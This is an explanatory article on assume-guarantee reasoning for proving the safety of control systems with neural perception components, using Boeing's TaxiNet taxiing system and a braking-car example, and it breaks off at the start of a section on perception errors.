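# Assume-guarantee reasoning about control systems that contain AI, and what it guarantees that simulation testing cannot

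## What does it mean to guarantee the safety of a control system that contains AI?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method of proving that a system made of several parts is safe. An engineer proves that one part behaves well under a stated condition on the other parts, called the assumption, and then shows that the other parts meet that condition. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, researchers at NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, proposed the method for vehicles and aircraft that contain neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They argued that existing design and testing procedures assume a human in the loop and do not suit systems with advanced autonomy. The usual alternative to proof is simulation testing, in which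 engineers run a computer model of the system in many sampled situations and count the failures.

### The closed loop

A control system that perceives its surroundings has four parts. A sensor, such as a camera, takes a reading of the world. A perception network, which is a neural network trained for the purpose, turns the reading into an estimate of where the system is. A controller chooses a command on the basis of the estimate. The command acts on the plant, the physical process under control, such as a car or an aircraft. The plant moves, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, write one turn of it as four steps:

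- r is a random draw from ρ(s), the readings that the sensor can produce in state s;
- y = p(r), the estimate that the perception network p computes from the reading;
- u = g(y), the command that the controller g chooses;
- s′ = f(s, u), the next state of the plant.

The first step is random because the same aircraft position can produce many different images, depending on light, weather and the state of the camera.

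In many systems the perception network is the only learned component, and the controller is a few lines of conventional code. In others, a network makes the decisions. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 small networks to issue turn advisories based on five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and its speed.

In a closed loop, an error in one part changes the input that part later receives. A wrong estimate leads to a wrong command, the aircraft moves off the centre line, and the camera then records a view that may be rare in the training data. An error can also be harmless, if the controller would have chosen the same command without it. Whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway therefore depends on the whole loop. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) divides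 the field into research that proves properties of the network alone and research that proves properties of the whole loop.

### Boeing's taxiing system

Boeing developed an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway or runway. The system was part of a programme on assured autonomy at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and researchers have since used it as a test case for verification. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), written by a team that included Boeing engineers, describes how it works. A camera on the right wing faces forward. A perception network called TaxiNet takes the camera image and outputs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle between its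 nose and that line. A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version that has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a larger one, with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Boeing has continued to work on automated taxiing and has reported demonstrations with a single-engine Cessna at a NASA facility in California, during which the pilots kept their hands largely off the controls (Boeing, 2025). The demonstrations are part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to work out what regulators should require of safety-related AI (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*).

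Boeing supplied two requirements for the taxiing system. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because beyond that it has left the taxiway. It must also never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it is hard to manoeuvre back from such an angle. Fremont and colleagues used a much stricter limit of 1.5 metres, also from Boeing. "Failure" therefore means something different in their results than it does under the 8-metre rule, so the two sets of figures can't be compared.

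### States, traces and models

A *state* is a description of the system at one moment, with all the detail the analysis needs. For the taxiing aircraft, "3 metres right of the line, nose 10 degrees to the left" is a state. A *trace* is one possible sequence of states or events, such as the successive positions, estimates and commands in a single taxi run.

A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite run. For example, if an aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, a recording that ends with it 8.1 metres away shows a violation. But no finite recording can refute the requirement that an aircraft eventually return to the centre line, because it might still do so later. Fremont and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a deadline. An aircraft that starts off the line must come within 1.5 metres of it in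 ten seconds and stay there until the run ends.

A *model* is the mathematical description about which a proof or a simulation speaks. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a compact one for the taxiing aircraft, with p for the distance from the line, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle:

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

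Here v is the taxi speed of 5 metres per second, L is the distance of 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and Δt is the length of a time step. The controller sets φ to a weighted sum of the network's two estimates, p̂ and θ̂, and does not use the true position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which still uses the taxiing problem as a benchmark, uses the rule φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂.

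Many proof tools need a finite number of states, so researchers cut the continuous values into intervals. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use three intervals for each quantity in their coarsest model:

| Quantity | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre line | −8 to −2.7 m | −2.7 to 2.7 m | 2.7 to 8 m |
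| Heading | −35° to −11.67° | −11.67° to 11.66° | 11.66° to 35° |

That makes nine combinations, plus an error state for an aircraft that has left the taxiway or turned too far. The controller can command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. Watson and colleagues use five distance intervals, with boundaries at 1.6 and 4.8 metres on either side. The finest model in *Assumption Generation* has 101 distance intervals.

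Two wrong estimates are enough to reach the error state in the coarsest model. The aircraft starts in the middle, pointing straight. The network places it on the right, so the controller commands a left turn, which puts the aircraft in the left interval with its nose to the left. If the network next returns "middle, straight", the controller commands straight ahead and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Other errors don't change the command. If the first estimate had been "left of the line, nose to the right", it would have been wrong about both position and heading, but the controller would still have correctly commanded straight ahead.

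An *abstraction* is a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the thing it replaces, and possibly others. A component that may return any estimate at any moment is an abstraction of every perception network, since it can produce any sequence of estimates a real network could. An abstraction is useful because if we prove that it has no unsafe behaviours, we know the original has none either.

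Not every simplification has this property. The nine-state model treats a heading of 10 degrees as straight, and an aircraft in the model that points and steers straight never leaves its distance interval. Under the equations above, an aircraft with that heading that steers straight drifts sideways at 5 sin 10°, or about 0.87 metres per second, and crosses from the middle of the taxiway into the next interval in just over three seconds. The nine-state model is therefore a model of the taxiing aircraft but not an abstraction of those equations, and a proof about the model does not guarantee anything about the equations without a further argument.

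An *invariant* is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. If every estimate is correct, the single state "middle, straight" is an invariant of the nine-state model, because the controller commands straight ahead and the aircraft stays in that state. Invariants let a proof cover runs of unlimited length, because it is enough to check that the system starts inside the set, that every step from a state in the set ends in the set, and that the set contains no unsafe state.

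### Why a network resists proof

Established techniques can handle the controller and the plant, though not always easily. They can't handle the perception network, and the most obvious reason is its size. Tran and Xiang note that checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The number of possible inputs is as much of a problem as the number of parameters. An image of 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 216,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 520,000 digits.

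Verification tools have improved a great deal, as an annual competition shows. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The largest network in their benchmarks has 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified for it concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. One benchmark does include a property that must hold over an entire bounded state space, but its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

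The next obstacle is that nobody has written down what the network should do, and more computing power would not remove it. A specification for TaxiNet would have to define, for every possible image, whether it shows a taxiway and from what position. Developers instead rely on labelled examples. Boeing's partners worked with 11,108 images, each labelled with its true distance and heading, but these labels don't define the right answer for any other image. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu observed in 2018 that the research community had no agreed formal definition of correctness for such components.

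An engineer also cannot assume that an image close to a labelled one will get a similar answer. Noise too faint to see can change an image classifier's output, and so can ordinary conditions. Fremont and colleagues noticed that TaxiNet performed erratically on cloudless afternoons and suspected the aircraft's shadow, which moves across the image at that time of day. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. When they repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, every run met the requirement, so the fault was in perception, not the controller.

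### Three claims that sound alike

People who call such a system safe may have any of three statements in mind.

The claim that no failure occurred in the runs tried covers only those runs. Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, with random times of day, weather and starting positions, and the original TaxiNet left the runway in 9.1% of them. Even if the figure had been zero, it would have held only for those runs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats searching for a failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and a search that targets likely failures and finds none still covers only the runs it made.

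*The failure probability is below p.* This claim also covers runs that nobody has tried, but only once someone has specified the length of a run and how often each situation occurs. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet put the heading in the right interval for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, so a failure probability means little unless we know how much of the taxiing takes place in the dark. *Closed-loop Analysis* states that its probabilities hold if the test images are independent draws from the conditions of operation and those conditions do not change. Even a small p allows failures. If the failure probability is one in a thousand per run, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand independent runs is 63%.

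*No failure in any behaviour of the model, if A holds.* Here A is an assumption about whatever the model leaves open, such as the errors of the perception network. With M for the model and P for the safety property, the claim reads:

for every trace σ of M: if σ satisfies A, then σ satisfies P.

The guarantee covers every trace that satisfies A, however rare, and involves no sampling or probability. A single bad trace that satisfies A refutes it. *Assumption Generation* gives a simple example. When A is "every estimate is correct", a program that checks all traces of the nine-state model finds none that reaches the error state. This result is of little use alone because TaxiNet's estimates are often wrong. Without A the claim is false, as the run with two wrong estimates shows. A useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption weak enough for a real network to meet and strong enough to keep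 the aircraft on the taxiway.

Turning the conditional claim into a probability requires additional evidence. If A fails in at most a fraction q of runs, then the model also fails in at most a fraction q, but the proof does not give the value of q. The simulation results, like the proof, are about a model, because the 4,000 runs took place in X-Plane, a flight simulator that describes an aircraft, an airfield and the light mathematically.

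*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on testing and formally verifying autonomous systems, classifies the search for failures and the estimation of their probability as sampling methods, and the computation of all reachable states as a formal method. Each method can lead to a claim that a system is "safe". Which of the three claims can each method support, and what must be true of the world before the claim applies to a real aircraft?

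## How does assume-guarantee reasoning prove a whole system safe from proofs about its parts?

A proof about a whole system has to cover every combination of its parts' states. Ten parts with ten states each have up to ten billion combinations. In a system like the taxiing aircraft, one part is also a network that nobody has a specification for. Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces the large proof with a smaller one for each part. Each has the form "no failure in any behaviour of the model, if A holds".

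### The triple and the basic rule

The basic statement of the method is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which links a component M to the property P it should ensure and to an assumption A about its surroundings. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, define it as true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. With E for whatever surrounds M, and ‖ for components running together, this reads:

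for every E: if E ‖ M satisfies A, then E ‖ M satisfies P.

When two components run together, they perform shared events at the same time and take their other steps independently. If we delete everything that doesn't involve M from a trace of the combined system, we get a trace of M. The triple ⟨true⟩ M ⟨P⟩ makes no assumptions, so M has to ensure P in any surroundings.

A computer can check a triple about finite-state components without trying every possible E. The engineer extends P with an error state that the system enters as soon as it violates P, runs A, M and the extended P together, and searches for a path to the error state. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the triple is true exactly when no such path exists. A replaces the rest of the system during the check, so the check takes little computation if A is much smaller than what it replaces.

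For a system with two parts, M1 and M2, the basic rule is:

from ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ M1 ‖ M2 ⟨P⟩.

The rule is sound, meaning that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. When M1 and M2 run together, M2's part of every trace is itself a trace of M2. M2 satisfies A in every environment, so every trace of the combined system satisfies A. M1 ensures P in every system that satisfies A, so every trace also satisfies P.

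Engineers say that a proof of ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩ discharges the assumption. As with the taxiing aircraft, A must be strong enough to prove M1 safe and weak enough for M2 to satisfy. If the whole system is safe, a complete description of M2 is always a suitable assumption. But a proof that uses it is no easier than checking the whole system, so the engineer needs something simpler. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried the method on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on constructing suitable simplified modules to stand in for the real ones.

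The rule extends to longer chains. With three parts, M3 satisfies A2 in any environment, M2 ensures A1 assuming A2, and M1 ensures P assuming A1.

### A car that brakes for an obstacle

A car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The controller receives a distance reading every 0.1 seconds, accurate to within 2 metres. It starts braking at the first reading of 44 metres or less and doesn't release the brakes until the car has stopped. The safety property P is that the car never reaches the obstacle.

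1. Suppose that the controller receives a reading and does not brake. The reading was above 44 metres, so the true distance was above 42 metres.
2. The car covers at most 20 × 0.1 = 2 metres before the next reading. It is therefore still more than 40 metres away when that reading arrives.
3. If the controller now brakes, the car has more than the 40 metres it needs. If it doesn't, the reading was again above 44 metres and step 1 applies again.

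A car that has not yet started braking is therefore always more than 40 metres from the obstacle, provided this was true at the first reading. This invariant holds for drives of any length.

The threshold of 44 metres is the sum of the stopping distance, the largest error and the distance covered between readings. For a speed v, a deceleration a, an error bound ε and an interval Δt, the threshold must be at least v²/(2a) + ε + vΔt. If the engineer had chosen 43 metres, the car could be 41.1 metres away when the controller reads 43.1 and does not brake. Braking would then start at 39.1 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at 3 m/s.

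The proof uses several assumptions, and a different part of the car, or of the world, has to make each one true:

| Assumption | What has to discharge it |
|---|---|
| Each reading is within 2 m of the true distance | The sensor and the perception software |
| A reading reaches the controller every 0.1 s, without gaps or delay | The sensor and the on-board computer |
| The speed is never above 20 m/s | The speed controller |
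| The controller brakes at the first reading of 44 m or less and does not release | The controller's code |
| The car slows by at least 5 m/s² from the moment of the command | The brakes and tyres, on a road with enough grip |
| The obstacle does not move towards the car | The operating domain |
| The car is more than 40 m away at the first reading | The range of the sensor and the operating domain |

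No component of the car can guarantee the road's grip or the obstacle's behaviour, so the assumptions about them stay in the final statement as conditions on where and when people may use the car.

To apply the basic rule, let M1 be the controller together with the car, M2 the sensing, and A the statement that every reading is within 2 metres of the truth. The three steps above prove ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩, with the other rows of the table as part of the model. We still have to prove ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩, which is about the sensing alone.

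The proof doesn't use all of A. A reading that is too short only makes the car brake early, and an error at long range doesn't matter as long as the controller still brakes in time. Step 1 needs only that the reading is 44 metres or less whenever the car is 42 metres or less from the obstacle. A perception system that reports 900 metres when the obstacle is 500 metres away meets this condition, though it violates A. For a car that travels at exactly 20 m/s, this is the weakest sufficient assumption on the readings, because if the controller fails to brake at 42 metres or less, its next chance comes at 40 metres or less, which is too late. For finite models, a computer can work out such assumptions automatically.

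### Contracts

A triple describes a component that already exists. Engineers often want to agree on what a component must do before anyone builds it, so they use a contract (A, G), where A is an assumption and G is a guarantee. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) compares a contract to the information in a component's datasheet. A component satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G holds for all its behaviour, so it may do anything when A is false. An environment is valid for the contract if it satisfies A.

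One contract refines another if a component built to it can replace a component built to the other. The condition for (A, G) to refine (A′, G′) is:

A′ ⇒ A, and (G ∨ ¬A) ⇒ (G′ ∨ ¬A′).

The replacement works wherever the original had to work, and it may do only what the original was allowed to do. For example, a distance sensor accurate to 1 metre in all daylight refines a contract that requires accuracy to 2 metres in dry daylight.

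Composition gives the contract of two components that work together:

( (A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′), (G ∨ ¬A) ∧ (G′ ∨ ¬A′) ).

The guarantee, after the comma, is that both components keep their contracts. The assumption includes the terms A ∧ ¬G and A′ ∧ ¬G′ because the environment is not responsible for behaviour in which a component breaks its own contract. In all other cases, the environment must satisfy both assumptions.

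For the braking car, let D stand for daylight, R for a road with enough grip and E for "every reading is within 2 metres". The sensor's contract is (D, E), and the contract of the controller and car is (E ∧ R, P). Suppose D and R are true. If E is also true, both assumptions hold. If E is false, the sensor has broken its contract, and the term D ∧ ¬E covers that case. D ∧ R therefore satisfies the composed assumption without any outside guarantee of E. D gives E, and E together with R gives P. The composed contract therefore refines (D ∧ R, P), which means that in daylight and on a road with enough grip, the car does not reach the obstacle. This is the basic rule in a different notation, with E as the discharged assumption.

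Contracts also allow a calculation in the other direction. Given a target contract C for the whole and a contract C′ for a part that already exists, the quotient C/C′ is the least demanding contract for the missing part. Any component that meets it will, together with the existing part, meet the target. Its formula is:

( A ∧ (¬A′ ∨ G′), (A′ ∧ G) ∨ ¬A ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′) ).

Narter and colleagues work through an emergency-braking system in which the vehicle's contract guarantees that its speed stays within 0.5 m/s of the commanded speed. The target contract requires that the car, at its next speed, would still be at least 1 metre from the obstacle after one second. If the obstacle is d metres away, that speed must be at most d − 1 m/s. Because the vehicle may go 0.5 m/s faster than commanded, it is enough for the supervisor, which issues the commands, to command at most d − 1.5 m/s. The target contract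 also assumes that d is at least 1.5 metres, since the supervisor would otherwise have to command a negative speed.

These calculations are harder to automate than the formulas suggest, because the result should not mention internal quantities such as E or the commanded speed. Pacti, an open-source tool for contract-based design, eliminates such quantities automatically, but it could previously do so only for contracts that don't involve time. Tools such as OCRA and AGREE handle contracts with time, but they check a decomposition that a designer supplies and do not compute the missing contract. Narter and colleagues extended Pacti to a restricted language called GR(1), in which a contract consists of conditions on the start, conditions on every step, and conditions that must recur infinitely often. The exact answer cannot always be expressed in GR(1). When it can't, the procedure returns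 a somewhat stronger assumption or a somewhat weaker guarantee than necessary, and the result is still sound.

### When each part relies on the other

In the basic rule, M2 satisfies A without relying on M1. In closed loops, the components often depend on each other. For example, a perception network may be accurate only when the aircraft is near the centre line, where most of its training images were taken, and the aircraft stays near the centre line only if the network is accurate.

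An engineer can break some loops of this kind by proving things in the right order. Suppose the car's sensor is accurate to 2 metres only at speeds up to 20 m/s. The engineer first proves that the car never exceeds 20 m/s, whatever the sensor does. The sensor is therefore accurate to 2 metres, and with that accuracy the car stops in time. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a rule of this form circular because the car appears in both the first and last steps, but each step relies only on what the engineer has already proved.

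In a truly circular argument neither part comes first:

from "M1 ensures P1 if P2 holds" and "M2 ensures P2 if P1 holds", conclude that P1 and P2 both hold.

This rule is unsound. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, gives a short counterexample in which both components are free to do anything and P1 and P2 are the same property, P. Both premises then amount to "if P holds, P holds", which is true, but nothing makes P hold.

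Time provides the repair. The engineer proves that each guarantee holds for one step longer than the assumption it depends on:

- P1 and P2 both hold at step 0;
- if P2 has held up to step k, M1 ensures P1 up to step k + 1;
- if P1 has held up to step k, M2 ensures P2 up to step k + 1.

By induction, both properties hold at every step. If either were ever violated, there would be a first violation, at some step k + 1. Both properties would have held up to step k, and M1 and M2 have each been proved to behave correctly at step k + 1 given that, so the violation could not occur.

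For the taxiing aircraft, the induction step is that if the aircraft is near the line now, its position estimate is accurate, and an accurate estimate now keeps the aircraft near the line at the next step. The estimate affects the position only after a delay, because an aircraft takes time to move. Engineers can also build a delay in. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) studies a slow planner that gives commands to a fast controller. The planner samples the state at the start of each interval and holds its command constant until the next sample. Its command therefore never depends on what the controller is doing at the same instant, and the proof proceeds by induction over the intervals.

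The argument fails for properties that require something to happen eventually. Consider two cars at a junction:

Car 1 eventually crosses if car 2 eventually crosses.
Car 2 eventually crosses if car 1 eventually crosses.

If both cars wait forever, both statements are true and nobody crosses. The induction doesn't apply because there is no moment at which "eventually" is first violated. Takayama and colleagues treat safety and reaching the goal differently for a related reason. In their design, the fast controller keeps the system safe whatever the planner commands. Reaching the goal requires the planner and controller to cooperate, and the planner's interval must be at least as long as the controller needs to settle.

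Circular assumptions can permit behaviour that a more cautious analysis would forbid. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two learning agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0. But if agent 2 is obliged always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1. In the paper's method, each agent relies on the obligations of all the others. To keep this sound, a program checks the whole set of obligations together before the agents use it, and the obligations may only be safety properties.

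### Safe systems that a circular rule misses

A circular rule needs a side condition, such as the requirement that guarantees hold for one step longer than assumptions. A side condition that is too strict excludes safe systems. The ideal rule would be both sound and complete. In Maier's sense, a rule is complete if its side condition is true whenever its premises and conclusion are true. Maier proved that no circular rule can be both sound and complete if it examines the components one at a time, which is the purpose of splitting the proof.

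An example adapted from the proof shows why. Two components must agree on every event, which is either *a* or *b*. Component number n can produce *a* forever, or it can switch permanently to *b* after exactly n *a*'s. The safety property is that *b* never occurs. If the two components have different numbers, they can't switch together, so *b* never occurs. If they have the same number, they can switch together, and the property fails.

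The circular premises hold whether or not the pair is safe, because "if *b* never occurs, this component does not produce *b*" is trivially true. The side condition therefore has to distinguish safe pairs from unsafe ones, using a fixed number of yes-or-no tests on each component separately. There are infinitely many components but only finitely many patterns of results, so two different components, say numbers 3 and 8, must produce the same pattern when they are in first place. The pair (3, 8) is safe and the pair (8, 8) is not, but the test results are the same for both, so the rule must either accept both, which makes it unsound, or reject both and miss a safe system.

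The theorem means that a system may still be safe when a circular proof fails. A proof that succeeds under a sound rule can still be trusted. The basic rule avoids the problem because the engineer can invent an assumption, such as "the other component switches only after 8 *a*'s" in the example. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) found a circular rule that is both sound and complete. It also uses additional statements of this kind, which only have to describe the interface between the components, but a person or program still has to find them. Maier notes that the proofs about the parts become simpler, but the search for a proof becomes harder.

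### From hand-written to learned assumptions

The method grew out of research on programs that run at the same time and interfere with one another. In 1981 Misra and Chandy published a proof method for networks of processes that exchange messages. Their specifications already had the inductive form, in which a process that has received only correct messages so far will send a correct message next. In 1983 Jones published a method for programs that share memory. Each program has a *rely* condition, which limits the changes that other programs may make to the memory, and a *guarantee* condition, which limits the changes it may make itself. In 1984 Pnueli brought the approach to temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually". In 1995 Abadi and Lamport described each component by a logical formula and combined components by joining their formulas with "and". They also gave conditions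 under which circular arguments about such formulas are sound.

In all this work a person had to write the assumptions, and for a long time that difficulty kept the method out of wide use. In 2003 Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu automated the step with L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown finite-state machine by asking questions about it. The learner proposes an assumption A, and a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a finite model, tests it in two stages:

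1. It checks ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩. If M1 can still violate P, then A is too weak, and the learner receives the offending trace and makes A stricter.
2. It checks ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩. If this holds, the proof is complete. If M2 violates A, the program replays the offending trace with M1. Either the trace leads to a real violation of P, which the program reports, or it is harmless and the learner relaxes A to allow it.

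Păsăreanu and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a small communication channel. One component takes an input, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. The other receives it, produces an output and acknowledges. The property to prove is that inputs and outputs alternate. The learning algorithm's first assumption is that the receiving component may acknowledge at any time but never produces an output. This is too weak, because an acknowledgement without an output lets the sender take a second input too early. The next assumption allows an output directly after a send and forbids an acknowledgement at that point. Both checks succeed with this assumption, which completes the proof.

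The procedure always ends, either with a proof or a real violation. If the weakest assumption has n states, the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals, and it often stops earlier because a stricter assumption is good enough. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke, 2012) later extended the learning of assumptions to systems with probabilities.

### Does splitting a proof save work?

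Once programs could generate assumptions, researchers could test whether splitting a proof reduces the computation needed. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, compared split proofs with checking the whole system at once. They tried every way of dividing each system into two groups of components, so that a poor choice of split would not decide the result. They used two verification programs, FLAVERS and LTSA, and enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated components.

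Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems in only a few cases than checking the whole system at once could, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The researchers called the results discouraging. Cobleigh's doctoral thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning* (2007), also reports the study and reaches the same conclusion.

Păsăreanu and colleagues, including Cobleigh, describe earlier experiments on two of the test systems more favourably. The experiments covered four properties of a simulated petrol station and nine of a graphical user interface called Chiron, and learning did better than checking the whole system on most of these properties. The two accounts are compatible, because a method can do better at a given size without making it feasible to check much larger systems. For their own tests, Păsăreanu's group deliberately chose properties on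 which learning had done badly.

The original procedure learned assumptions about every event that the components share, although many of them don't affect the property. A newer version starts with only the shared events that appear in the property and adds others when a false alarm shows that they matter. In an example with one server and two clients, an assumption about all eight shared events needed eight states, while an assumption about four of those events needed three states.

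The improvement was large. The group ran 16 tests in which they split the systems into all their components, with a limit of 30 minutes and 1 GB of memory. The original procedure finished one test, and the new version finished 13. But checking the whole system was still faster in 15 of the 16. For the petrol station with five customers it took 0.78 seconds, against 46.9 seconds for the split proof. The exception came from a model of flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for shared resources and the rover must never drive and communicate at the same time:

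| Users | Whole system | Split proof, new version | States in the largest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 s | 1.60 s | 6 |
| 3 | 0.111 s | 4.76 s | 8 |
| 4 | 1.46 s | 13.68 s | 10 |
| 5 | 27.73 s | 35.23 s | 12 |
| 6 | reached its limit after 600 s | 91.82 s | 14 |

When the number of users rose from four to five, the time to check the whole system grew by a factor of 19, and the time for the split proof grew by a factor of 2.6. The split proof eventually became faster because its assumption grew by only two states per user. In Chiron, by contrast, the assumptions for one property grew to between 76 and 114 states. The split proof of that property failed at every size except the smallest, while checking the whole system took under two seconds each time. Splitting saves work when a small assumption is enough, but engineers usually can't tell in advance whether one will be.

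A model checker can examine every component of these systems completely, so it could also check each whole system, at least for small sizes. This usually isn't possible when the control loop includes a perception network. An engineer who can't check ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩ for the network can still use the controller and the plant to compute A, the condition the network has to meet for the system to be safe.

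## How can a perception network without a specification be brought into the proof?

In the taxiing system, M1 is the controller together with the aircraft's motion, and M2 is the camera together with the perception network. *Assumption Generation* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) leaves M2 out of the analysis. A program lets the network's estimates take any value at every step, finds all the ways M1 could then reach an unsafe state, and derives a condition on the estimates that rules out those ways. This condition serves as the network's specification, so nobody has to write one in advance.

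M2 keeps the camera and the network together because separating them would require a description of every image the camera can take from each position, which nobody can provide. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, points out that the pair has a much simpler task, which is to turn a true position into an estimated one. Anyone who knows the true position can tell whether the estimate is right. The proof therefore deals only with two true values and two estimates, instead of the 216,000 numbers in a TaxiNet image.

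### Computing the weakest assumption

The engineer first checks M1 with perfect estimates. The taxiing model passes this check, so any remaining failure must come from wrong estimates. A program then builds the assumption in five steps:

1. It combines M1 with the negation of P, so that every unsafe run ends in an error state. It then hides all events that the camera and network play no part in, such as the steering commands. Only the true states and the estimates stay visible.
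2. It propagates the errors backwards. If a hidden step leads to the error state, perception cannot prevent it, so the state before that step also counts as an error. The same applies when the aircraft arrives in a new true state, because perception has no influence on that event. The propagation stops at the estimates, which are the only events that perception determines.
3. It makes the resulting finite-state machine, or automaton, deterministic. With some events hidden, the same visible sequence can leave M1 in any of several states. The program merges these into one state, which counts as an error if any of its members does.
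4. It completes the automaton. Some events never occur at certain points in M1. The program sends them to an extra state without any restrictions, because they cannot lead to an accident.
5. It removes the error state and every transition into it. The remaining automaton is the assumption.

Suppose that, in the nine-state model, the aircraft is in the left interval with its nose to the left. If the controller commands straight ahead, the aircraft leaves the taxiway. If it commands a left turn, the aircraft turns more than 35 degrees away from the line. Only a right turn is safe. Six of the nine possible estimates trigger one of the unsafe commands, and step 2 moves the error from the commands back to those six estimates. Step 5 removes them, which leaves three. The same reasoning for every state that the aircraft can reach gives this table:

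| True position and heading | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates (of nine) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, straight | all | 9 |
| Left, straight | straight ahead, right | 6 |
| Right, straight | straight ahead, left | 6 |
| Middle, nose left | straight ahead, right | 6 |
| Middle, nose right | straight ahead, left | 6 |
| Left, nose left | right | 3 |
| Right, nose right | left | 3 |

The aircraft cannot reach the other two combinations, "left, nose right" and "right, nose left". In this model its nose points right only after it has moved one interval to the right, and the same holds for the left.

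Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the result, A, is the weakest assumption:

for every M2: M2 satisfies A if and only if M1 ‖ M2 satisfies P.

Any camera and network that satisfy A therefore keep the model safe. The theorem also means that A excludes only unsafe combinations of camera and network. If M2 violates A, it can produce a sequence of estimates that the program removed because M1 can follow it into the error state, so the combined system is unsafe.

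The group ran the procedure on a laptop for seven models of the taxiing aircraft. The number of distance intervals varied from 3 to 101, and there were always three heading intervals. Four of the results are:

| Distance intervals | States in M1 | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

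The finest model distinguishes 303 possible estimates, so the method can handle hundreds of outputs, but the calculation slows sharply as the number of intervals grows. Going from 51 intervals to 101 made it 28 times slower. If the calculation becomes too slow, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates that the controller treats alike.

The assumptions in this second table refer only to the estimates, because the aircraft's true position is not available during operation. In all seven models, the assumption has 3n − 2 states, where n is the number of distance intervals. For the coarsest model, this equals the number of combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. The assumption in effect tracks where the aircraft must be, given the commands so far.

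Such a record is possible because the model has a known starting state and each command has only one effect. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface can change the effect of a command. If the model included these variations, step 3 would merge all the positions the aircraft might be in and rule out every estimate that is unsafe in any of them. The restrictions could become so tight that no sequence of estimates satisfied them. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption about the estimates alone can be empty in this way.

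### Which errors the network may make

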